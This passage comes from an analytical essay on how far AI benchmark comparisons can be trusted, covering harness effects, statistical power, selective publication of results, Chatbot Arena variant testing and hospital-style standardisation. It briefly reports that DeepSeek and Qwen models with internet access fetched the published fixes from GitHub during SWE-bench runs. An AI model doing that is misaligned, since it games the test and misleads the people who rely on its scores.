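In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether swapping the harness changes a score more than rerunning the same harness does. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted a larger set of 445. Every model had at least one rerun, and five had reruns in all three harnesses. Liu and Han blocked internet access because, in early trials that allowed it, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub 71% of the time. A developer that allows internet access can therefore report a score that partly measures how well the model finds published fixes.

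No harness was consistently best. On the hard tasks, each of the three harnesses came first with two models, and two tied for first with the seventh model. Results on the larger set, also in the table, were mostly close. Where a cell has two figures, the second is from a rerun.

| Model | Tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
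| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 445 | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 445 | 69.7% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% |

Four models and three pairs of harnesses give twelve differences on this larger set. For eight of them, the 90% confidence interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero, so a larger effect is unlikely. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the interval excluded differences of more than 2 points. On the hard set, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model changed 26%.

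One exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The probable cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. OpenCode lost 33 tasks in attempts that ended this way. Raising the limit helped, but not by enough to rule out chance. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, where OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 14 points over two runs. OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 tasks both times, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and then 20. With the same model on the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

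Harnesses differed more in cost. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve detectably more tasks.

### Why the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from single runs. Most of the studies that found wide spreads ran each combination of model and harness once, and a 5.7-point gap like the one on Terminal-Bench is no larger than the spread Bjarnason and colleagues found among ten runs of one unchanged agent. Vats and Golev compared three harnesses on 50 tasks, once each, and found gaps of 0 to 8 points. Only the largest was distinguishable from zero, and barely. Even a statistically significant result from one run can mislead. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points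 below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference, but the difference was not significant over both runs together.

Chance can't explain the widest spreads. Some of those come from *adapters*, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han point out that in the study with the 27.4-point spread, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. That difference measures how well somebody connected the two programs, and we can learn little from it about the harness in normal use. Context limits explain other large effects, including Lewis's. His tight window held about 20,000 tokens, of which Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600.

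The remaining large effects depend on the model. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 repeatedly in two harnesses and found a gap of almost 29 points between its scores, which is too big to be luck. Training may contribute to such gaps, since other researchers have found that models trained on the records of one harness can lose as much as 29 points in another. On medical tasks, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) also found, in *MedicalHarness*, that no harness was best for all models. They attributed about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and how well it suited the model.

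These findings are compatible. A harness can ruin a good model's score by cutting off its answers, filling its context window or offering tools it can't use. Once a harness avoids these failures, further engineering seems to add little to the score. Liu and Han's bounds apply to three mature products with ample context, mostly on one kind of task, so they don't rule out a large effect from a harness that an evaluator has just written.

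### How many tasks does a comparison need?

A small test can miss even a large difference. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, two runs typically had different results on about six, and only those six can show which side is better. They calculate that a test of this size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points. A test with 445 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

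A standard approximation gives similar results for other sizes of test. Suppose two systems each attempt the same n tasks once, and exactly one of them succeeds on a share d of the tasks. The smallest true gap that the comparison will detect four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

gap = 2.8 × √(d/n)

For 445 tasks and d = 13%, the formula gives 4.8 points. The table shows how many tasks a comparison needs, found by rearranging the formula. It uses Liu and Han's typical rates of disagreement on hard tasks, which are 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model.

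| True gap | Tasks needed if d = 13% | Tasks needed if d = 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 410 | 820 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 2,260 |
| 2 points | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 1 point | 10,200 | 20,400 |

SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so a single run of each system can't reliably detect the gaps of 2 or 3 points that developers often announce. Reruns help, and if all the disagreement at d = 13% came from chance, averaging five or six runs of each system would be enough to detect a 2-point gap. But that result would hold only for those 500 tasks, and a new set of coding problems might favour the other system.

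### How large a gap deserves belief?

If two developers report 76% and 79% on SWE-bench Verified, each from one run in its own harness, the 3-point gap is almost no evidence of which system is better. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of one agent typically varied by 1.5 points or more around their average, so two equally good agents could easily finish 4 points apart. If each developer averages five runs, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of the harness, which could still be as large as 5 points between good products. A gap below 5 points is therefore not enough to rank two systems, even when both developers report careful averages.

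A gap of 5 to 10 points is some evidence that the higher-scoring agent is better, provided that both developers averaged several runs, blocked access to the published fixes and gave their models enough context. The gap may still come from the harness, but that matters mainly to someone who wants to use the language model in a different product. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B was in this range, and a customer using that combination would have solved fewer tasks.

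A gap of more than about 15 points between two self-reports probably reflects a real difference between the finished agents. Harness effects can be larger than that, as DeepSeek's 57.6% and Epoch's 33% show, but in that case an outsider had picked the harness. A developer has a strong incentive to notice if its own model can't call its tools, so such a failure is less likely in two self-reports. But only running both models in the same working harness, or preferably several, can show whether the models themselves are 15 points apart.

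These thresholds are useful only when scores are far enough below the maximum for a gap to appear. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading models from several companies have reached about 96% or 97%. One percentage point on this benchmark is five tasks, and OpenAI found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks.

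## What does a developer's freedom to choose do to the evidence?

Developers choose which results to publish as well as how to run their tests. Publishing only some results can make a system look better than it is, even if all the tests are equally hard and every published score is correct. Adjusting for difficulty can't correct for this, because that would require the results the developer left out.

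### Publishing the best three of ten

Suppose a developer tests a system on ten benchmarks that are equally hard and equally relevant to its customers. The system's true level, meaning its average over all benchmarks of this kind, is 70%. Its scores on individual benchmarks are normally distributed around that level with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, its best score will be 74.6%, its second-best 73.0% and its third-best 72.0%. If the developer publishes only these three, readers will see an average of 73.2%, which is 3.2 points too high even though each score is accurate. A rival system with a true level of 72% would look worse if its developer published all ten scores.

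The inflation depends on how many benchmarks the developer ran, which readers often don't know.

| Benchmarks run | Average of the best three | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.0% | none |
| 5 | 71.7% | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 73.2% | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 74.4% | 4.4 points |

The gain from choosing benchmarks also grows with the scatter in a system's scores. A system with a standard deviation of 6 points would gain 6.4 points from the same best-three-of-ten rule, 3.2 more than the less variable system. Two equally good systems could therefore appear 3.2 points apart even if both developers ran ten benchmarks and published their best three.

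If the scatter is pure luck, an outsider who reruns the three published benchmarks will get about 70% and discover the problem. But if the system really is better at those three kinds of task, the outsider will get the same high scores as the developer, and readers may still overestimate the system's general ability.

### How far selection can go

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing datasets. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets commonly used in the field, such as sales and traffic records, and ranked the methods by their percentage error. Then, for each method, they looked for the small groups of datasets on which it ranked highest.

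A researcher free to pick any four datasets, reportedly the number most studies use, could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures rose to 54% and 92%. Increasing the number from three to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but a careful choice of six could still put 77% of the methods in the top three. One method, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet it could come first on a chosen group of five. These figures show how much a researcher could change the rankings by choosing datasets, but not how often researchers do so.

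*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrated the same problem with a deliberately pointless method for classifying data series. The method discarded the first quarter of every series and then applied a standard distance measure. On 20 chosen datasets it clearly beat the same measure applied to the complete series, but the advantage disappeared on the full archive. The paper also quotes a study that used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets without explaining why, so readers could not check whether the choice was harmless.

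### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. Companies can test unreleased models there under invented names, and LMArena publishes a rating only for the version a company releases.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

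To see how much a company could gain by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scored highest, researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to the leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A company that released the higher-scoring version would move up the leaderboard in either case, but with the identical copies the improvement would be entirely due to luck.

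LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so their ratings did not really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps only its highest rating benefits from this kind of random difference.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues described their simulation's result inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

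A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would add 10 to 20 points to the highest score among 27 equally good variants, much less than 100. On average, the highest-scoring variant will score about two standard errors above its true rating. LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, while the margins on the two identical copies imply about 10 if they are ordinary 95% intervals.

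*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, separates this luck from real differences between variants. It argues that the leaderboard has worked as intended if a company tests several variants and releases the one that is truly better. The lucky part of the rating also fades as new visitors vote. This is a good argument as long as the public gets the same model that earned the rating, which did not happen with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it listed was customised for human preference. LMArena then added the public version to the site.

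Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). A developer that does this can publish a table of excellent scores even though no single model achieved all of them.

If a company tests more than 10 variants at once, LMArena has said it will label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model has collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the rating. But the policy won't reveal the ratings of the variants that the company withdrew, which Willison considered valuable evidence of how good a company is at building models.

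### Do developers' favourite benchmarks flatter their models?

According to *GardenBench* (2026), providers conventionally publish a new model's strong benchmark results and leave out the weaker ones. The effect of this selection is hard to measure because outsiders can't see the missing scores. But they can run benchmarks that developers ignore and check whether the models do worse on those.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared nine recent benchmarks for which at least one of eight leading AI companies had published a score with ten for which none had. It estimated each model's general capability separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks for which companies had published scores. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals about two and a half months of progress.

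The difference was not statistically significant. When Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random, gaps this large appeared fairly often, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. This is evidence against very large effects, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate one. The test could also miss an important kind of selection, because if OpenAI had published a score on a benchmark and Google had hidden a bad one, the benchmark would still have counted as published for both.

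The same study found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. If each company published only its scores on the benchmark that suited it, both could appear to be ahead even though the scores were accurate.

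Another test found no evidence of selective reporting. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examined 1,122 comparisons between an AI method and an existing scientific one. Researchers were not significantly more or less likely to report the cost of computation when the AI method performed better (p = 0.814). However, this test would not detect researchers who hid high costs regardless of performance, because a method can perform well and still be expensive.

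Some auditors look for benchmarks that several developers have chosen. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks in five companies' release reports and kept those that appeared in at least two, assuming that these were not just one company's lucky pick. This makes it harder for one company's preferences to determine the list, but it doesn't help if all the companies avoid the same subject because all their models are bad at it.

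### What Evaluation Cards found

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of published results. By June 2026 it covered 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no other party's score to compare it with.

The single report often comes from an outsider, so 98.2% is not the share of results that developers reported about their own systems. OpenAI supplied only 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1% of those for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. A developer's choices therefore matter most for agents, where outsiders have done the least checking.

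Reuel and colleagues also compared scores that several organisations had reported on the same measure for the same model and benchmark. They flagged a disagreement if the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is 5 points for a percentage score, and found one in 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%). The proportion was 7.2% among all of the roughly 900 combinations of model and benchmark that more than one party had reported, but most of these probably had no two scores on the same measure to compare.

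A disagreement of 5 points isn't necessarily a sign of bias. The flag shows that two scores differ, but not whether the developer's was higher. It also doesn't account for chance, so on a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers are enough to trigger it. Some of the largest disagreements didn't involve the developer. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 on a knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact, another outside organisation, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models. GPT-5's score on a mathematics test ranged from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

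The collection doesn't include every public result, and it can't include unpublished ones. Even if every pair of scores in it agreed, developers could still be hiding their worst benchmark results. The 51.9% figure is good evidence that scores from different sources need checking before anyone compares them, but it is almost no help in estimating how much developers cherry-pick.

### Why silence does not force developers to publish

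In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect companies to publish even bad results. Buyers who know that a seller is withholding information can assume the news is bad. Economists call such situations persuasion games. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) explains that sellers in these games provide verifiable information to influence what buyers do.

Suppose four developers have scored 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test, and buyers know that all four took it. If nobody publishes, buyers will assume each developer has the average score, 75. The developers with 80 and 90 therefore publish to improve their reputations. Buyers now assume the two silent developers average 65, so the one with 70 publishes too. Only the developer with 60 has no reason to publish, but buyers can work out its score anyway.

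This argument holds only if developers lose little by disclosing results. Suppose publishing is worthwhile only if it raises a developer's reputation by more than 8 points. The developers with 80 and 90 still publish, but the one with 70 would gain only 5 points and stays silent. Buyers then can't distinguish it from the developer with 60. Running an agent on hundreds of long tasks can be expensive, and publication can have other drawbacks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers may worry that examples from tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge would reveal security-sensitive information.

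Buyers must also know which tests the developer ran. With at least 635 benchmarks available, a missing score may mean that the developer did badly or that it never ran the test. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) shows that if buyers can't tell how much data a seller has, the seller's best strategy is roughly to publish a large set of results that looks like what a higher-quality seller would normally have. Such a set would include some mediocre results, so a few poor scores in a developer's table don't prove that it has published everything. A developer with more results to choose from can build a more convincing set, which gives large companies an advantage.

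Finally, buyers have to be suspicious enough when results are missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to show it to another. Players showed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players who were shown nothing were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Customers for AI systems rarely get that feedback, because the missing scores usually stay missing. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose something.

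A law that requires publication solves only part of the problem. California made companies report their disengagements, but the companies could still improve their figures by choosing where to drive.

### When selected results are still informative

Readers can learn a lot from selected results if they know how the developer selected them. A reader who knows that a developer ran ten benchmarks and published the best three, and how much scores usually vary, can subtract 3.2 points from the published average.

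The corrected figure can even be more precise than the average of a random sample of the same size. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) compared a random set of results with an equally large set that an interested party had picked as the best from a bigger collection. They found that if the scatter follows a bell curve, a decision maker who knows the size of the bigger collection learns more from the selected results. In the example above, the average of three random benchmarks has a standard error of 1.7 points. The corrected average of the best three out of ten has a standard error of 1.3, because the top scores in a bell curve vary less from one set of ten to the next. Publishing all ten would reduce the standard error to 0.9.

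Selection instead makes the results less informative if the scatter has a long upper tail, with a few results far above the rest, as in an exponential distribution. Picking the best results then means picking the least typical ones. Benchmark scores could look like this if contamination had inflated a few of them. In the boundary case, called the Gumbel distribution, selection raises the results by a predictable amount without making them more or less informative. If readers correct for this, the developer gains nothing from the extra tests it paid for.

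All of this depends on knowing how many results the developer had to choose from. If the developer ran ten benchmarks but a reader thinks it ran five, the reader will subtract only 1.7 points and still overestimate the system by 1.5. Di Tillio and colleagues found that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the reader, although selected results are sometimes still more useful than random ones.

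They also found that selection can help a reader who doesn't suspect it. If a hospital is so cautious that it rejects many good systems, inflated scores will lead it to accept more systems, both good and bad, and it may gain more from the good ones than it loses from the bad. This is little help to a hospital choosing between two rival systems, because the developer that selected more aggressively has an advantage.

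A fair comparison mainly requires developers to select results in the same way. If two systems have the same scatter and both developers publish their best three of ten benchmarks, the 3.2 points that selection adds to each average cancel out. If one developer publishes its best three of 20 instead, its system gets an unfair advantage of 1.2 points. Selected results are also much more informative when developers choose from the same set of benchmarks than when each brings its own.

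### Good reasons for choosing one's own test

Developers often have good reasons to choose different tests. A robotaxi company needs to test in the cities where it has permits and plans to carry passengers. A company that sells to hospitals has reason to pay for tests of medical knowledge, but one that sells a coding agent to banks has little.

*VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a test of AI systems in mental health, notes that a developer may reasonably release a benchmark along with a model if existing tests are too easy for the model or don't cover something it can do. But releasing the two together can make the model look better than its competitors, especially if the developer trained it with that benchmark in mind and it then ranks first.

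Even a sensible decision can leave readers without information they need. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created, and later used it to advertise its o3 model. Harder problems were needed, but Branford and Kraft report two facts that readers needed to judge the score: the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

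Even when a developer has an innocent reason for leaving out results, the remaining results can be unrepresentative if that reason is related to the score. If a developer skips seven of ten benchmarks because they are expensive, the average of the other three will be representative unless the system does worse on expensive benchmarks, perhaps because they contain longer tasks. If the developer instead keeps the three that matter most to its customers, it has probably worked hardest to improve the system at those tasks, so the average is a good guide for those customers but too optimistic for everyone else.

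## When does adjusting to a common task mix work?

An observer can often correct for a difference in task mix if developers report their results for each kind of task, but can't recover results that a developer never published. Medical statisticians have long made such corrections because the public wants to compare hospitals that treat very different patients. Most importantly, each system must have faced every kind of task in the comparison, and each kind must mean the same thing in both tests. If the meanings differ, the adjusted comparison can be further from the truth than the raw one.

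### Direct standardisation

*Direct standardisation* estimates how two systems would have scored if both had faced the same task mix. The observer sorts both developers' tasks into the same kinds, calculates each system's success rate on each kind, and chooses a common mix. Each system's adjusted score is the average of its success rates, weighted by each kind's share of that mix. With an even mix of easy and hard tasks, A's published 85% became 65%, and B's 63.5% became 72.5%.

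The new figure is often less precise than the published one. Suppose A's developer ran 1,000 tasks, of which 100 were hard. On that mix, the 95% interval around A's 85% extends about 2 points either way. On an even mix, the hard tasks count for half of the score instead of a tenth, so luck in those 100 results matters five times as much. The standard error is

√(0.5² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 900 + 0.5² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

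and the interval widens to about 5 points either way. A new test of only about 260 tasks would be just as precise if half of them were hard. B's lead survives this loss of precision. If B's developer also ran 1,000 tasks, the gap of 7.5 points has a margin of error of about 5.4.

The comparison would no longer hold if A had run far fewer hard tasks. In the table, A's success rates stay the same and only the number of hard tasks among its 1,000 changes.

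| Hard tasks that A ran | Likely range for A's score on an even mix |
|---|---|
| 500 | 62.5% to 67.5% |
| 100 | 60% to 70% |
| 10 | about 50% to 80% |
| 0 | anywhere from 45% to 95% |

### Overlap and bounds

The range in the last row comes from missing data rather than chance. If A ran no hard tasks, its developer knows only that it solves 90% of easy ones. On an even mix, A would score 45% if it failed every hard task and 95% if it solved them all, and a million more easy tasks would not narrow that range. B's 72.5% falls inside it, so the data do not show which system is better. The missing condition is *overlap*, which means each system has faced every kind of situation in the comparison at least sometimes.

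The bounds can still be useful. Their width equals the share of the common mix taken up by the missing kind of task, so they are narrow for a customer with few hard tasks. If less than about 9% of the customer's tasks are hard, B wins even if A would solve every one of them. On an even mix, A would have to solve more than 55% of the hard tasks to beat B. A reader may have good reasons to think that unlikely, but the conclusion that B is better would then rest on those reasons and not on A's test.

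If one side has no cases of some kind, leaving that kind out of its calculation alone can reverse the comparison. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) describes two hospitals, one of which admits no children. That hospital's death rate is 20% higher than the other's for both adults and elderly patients. Children make up a quarter of the national mix, and leaving them out for the hospital that has none gives it a rate of 12 deaths per 100 admissions, against 15 for the better hospital. Rescaling its adult and elderly shares to add up to 1 gives 16 against 15, which still understates the difference. Comparing both hospitals on adults and elderly patients alone gives 16 against 13.3, which is the correct 20% difference but applies only to those patients.

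Overlap is rarer when the categories are finer. Nicholl and colleagues studied about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using a model with more than 5,000 combinations of diagnosis, age and other features. Every hospital had some combinations with no patients. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so it could fill at most a tenth of that many categories.

They grouped patients by risk instead of by features. A statistical model uses the records of all the hospitals to predict each patient's chance of dying. An elderly patient arriving for planned surgery and a young emergency patient may have the same predicted risk, which puts them in the same group. Each hospital then gets a death rate for each risk group, and direct standardisation proceeds as usual. About ten groups were enough. Two of the eight hospitals with the worst results under ordinary direct standardisation were not among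 the worst 40 under the new method. Someone comparing AI systems could likewise group tasks by predicted difficulty, which researchers can estimate from many systems' responses.

### Indirect standardisation

Outsiders may know a developer's total number of failures and its task mix, but not its results for each kind of task. They can then use *indirect standardisation*, which requires only the total, the mix and a set of standard failure rates for each kind of task, taken from elsewhere. They use the standard rates to calculate how many failures to expect on the developer's own mix, then divide the observed failures by the expected ones. Statisticians usually multiply the ratio by 100, so a result above 100 means more failures than expected.

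Suppose the standard is an older model that fails on 10% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failures per 100 tasks | 15 | 36.5 |
| Expected failures on its own mix | 12 | 24 |
| Ratio | 125 | 152 |
| Ratio if both had faced an even mix | 175 | 138 |

A has the better ratio, although B fails less often on both easy and hard tasks. Each system's overall ratio is an average of its ratios on easy and hard tasks, weighted by its expected failures on each. A fails twice as often as the older model on hard tasks, but these account for only a quarter of A's expected failures, compared with seven-eighths of B's. Each ratio correctly compares a system with the older model on that system's own task mix, but the two ratios may rank A and B incorrectly. They would rank them correctly if the mixes were the same, or if each system's failure rate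 were a constant multiple of the older model's on every kind of task.

Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, give an extreme example with two equally good hospitals. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, while the standard rates are 6% and 2%. The hospital that admits 20% of its patients urgently gets a standardized mortality ratio of 136, and the one that admits 80% urgently gets 61.

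Real hospitals differed less. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. No ratio changed by more than 5.5%, and the same hospitals made up the top five and the bottom five. The effects were larger when they did the same with an index of patients' other illnesses. One hospital's ratio rose from 95 to 123, which moved it from 23rd place to 57th. The problem grows as the mixes become more different. The Dutch hospitals' urgent shares ranged from 38% to 76%, and AI developers who choose their own tests can easily differ by more than that.

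### The dispute over hospital mortality ratios

In 1999 Brian Jarman and colleagues developed a standardised mortality ratio for English hospitals. Dr Foster Intelligence, a health-data company, published annual league tables of such ratios from 2001. In *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2009), Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues argued that the adjustment could increase the bias it was supposed to remove. The adjustment relied on the assumption that each risk factor, such as having several other illnesses, had the same relation to the risk of death in every hospital. Statisticians call mistaken reliance on this assumption the *constant risk fallacy*.

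In their hypothetical example, two identical hospitals each have 7,000 patients and 1,500 deaths. The first fully records its patients' other illnesses, but the second misses many of them, so its patients look healthier than they are and the model predicts only 743 deaths. The second hospital's ratio is 202, against 100 for the first, even though the raw death counts correctly showed no difference between them.

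Mohammed and colleagues then looked for this problem in four hospitals in the West Midlands. The hospital with the lowest mortality ratio also recorded the most diagnoses per patient, although other evidence did not suggest that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses over time, they differed less in how well the illness index predicted death.

They found a different problem with emergency admissions. Some hospitals admitted more people with minor problems as emergencies and sent them home the same day. Emergency patients who went home or died on the day of admission had a death rate of 46 per 1,000, compared with 107 for those who stayed longer. In the second year of data, these short stays made up 20.4% of emergencies at the hospital with the lowest ratio and 11.0% at the one with the highest. The model classed every emergency patient as high-risk, which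 made the first hospital's ratio too low.

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, from the research unit behind the ratios, replied in *Monitoring mortality* (2009) that the example of the two identical hospitals was extreme and artificial, and that the important question was how much real ratios changed. Later evidence partly supports them. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* found that leaving other illnesses out of the calculation changed the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. Poor recording of illnesses was therefore probably a modest problem for most trusts. But 16% is still a lot for a league table, and the figure does not cover the problem with emergencies.

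Researchers can also check adjustment methods against randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four methods of adjusting for differences between patients, and none adequately removed the bias from non-randomised comparisons. Mohammed and colleagues noted that, on average, the unadjusted results in this research agreed best with the randomised ones.

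Even a perfectly adjusted death rate may be a poor measure of the quality of care. According to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, Dr Foster listed Mid Staffordshire among England's five most improved hospital trusts in 2009, at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling". For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues had doctors review 3,400 deaths in 34 trusts. The doctors judged only 3.6% of the deaths probably avoidable, and trusts with higher mortality ratios did not have significantly more of them. The doctors often disagreed, which would have made a weak link harder to detect.

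England still publishes a ratio of this kind, but the health service no longer treats it as a ranking. For the year to March 2026, NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) put 11 trusts above the expected range, 99 within it and 8 below. It describes a high figure as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* says that ranking trusts by the ratio is inappropriate.

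Mohammed and colleagues offer a useful test for unsafe risk factors, which is whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age would not change, but an emergency label might. For AI systems, the equivalent question is whether another developer would have labelled the same task the same way.

Adjusting to a common task mix can create a gap between two equal systems if one developer mislabels task difficulty. Suppose developers D and E each run 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, and both systems solve 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so each solves 65% overall. D labels its tasks correctly, but E labels half of its easy tasks as hard, which raises its success rate on "hard" tasks to 56.7%. Direct standardisation to an even mix then gives E 73.3% and D 65%, even though the tie before adjustment was correct.

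Adjusting with measured quantities is safer than adjusting with labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* adjusts for patients' risk using their blood test results, which do not depend on how a hospital classifies its patients. For coding tasks, an observer could use the number of lines in the human programmer's fix instead of each developer's own judgment of which tasks are hard.

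### When can a result move to a new setting?

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name *domain shift*, a difference between the data on which someone trains or tests a system and the data it meets later. If only the mix differs, *importance weighting* can correct for it. Each result gets the weight

weight = share of this kind of task in the new setting / share in the original test

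To adjust A's results to an even mix, each hard task gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each easy task a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The weighted average is 65%, the same as before, because importance weighting is equivalent to direct standardisation when there are a few separate kinds of task. Importance weighting can also handle continuous features, such as a car's speed, if the observer can estimate how common each value is in both settings. It still requires overlap, because if A had run no hard tasks, their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero.

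The method also assumes that a system's success rate on each kind of task stays the same in the new setting. This assumption can fail badly if the same label covers harder cases there. *SEATauBench* (2026) tested customer-service agents in English and in fully localised Southeast Asian settings. Qwen3-235B's success rate on retail tasks fell from 59% in English, where retail was its best area, to 25% in the localised settings, where it was its worst. Reweighting the English results could not have predicted this drop, because the success rate on retail tasks changed, not their share.

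B's lead over A on an even mix depends on the same assumption. If A's hard tasks were much harder than B's, A might solve 60% of B's hard tasks despite solving only 40% of its own. A would then score 75% on an even mix of B's tasks, ahead of B's 72.5%, but B would still lead in the adjusted figures.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, work out when a causal effect from an experiment carries over to a new population that researchers can only observe. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark every place where the two populations may differ. They then use a set of algebraic rules, the *do-calculus*, to determine whether the existing experiment and observations from the new population are enough to calculate the effect there. These data are enough if the rules can confine all the marked differences to quantities that researchers can observe without a new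 experiment. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) illustrates this with three cases, which have counterparts in AI testing.

| What differs between the populations | AI counterpart | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People's ages | The share of hard tasks | Reweight the results to the new mix |
| How a measured stand-in for age relates to age, although the ages are the same | How two developers label equally hard tasks | Carry the result over unadjusted |
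| How an intermediate step responds to the treatment | How fast the same driving software travels in two cities | Measure the intermediate step in the new setting and reweight by that |

The first two cases can look identical in the data, because in both, one test has a larger share of tasks labelled "hard". Reweighting is correct if the tasks really are harder, and wrong if only the labelling differs, as it did for D and E. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how each developer chose and labelled its tasks, which more results of the same sort would not show. Reweighting by the recorded features also cannot fix the comparison if the settings differ in an unrecorded feature that directly affects success, such as how clearly the tasks are written.

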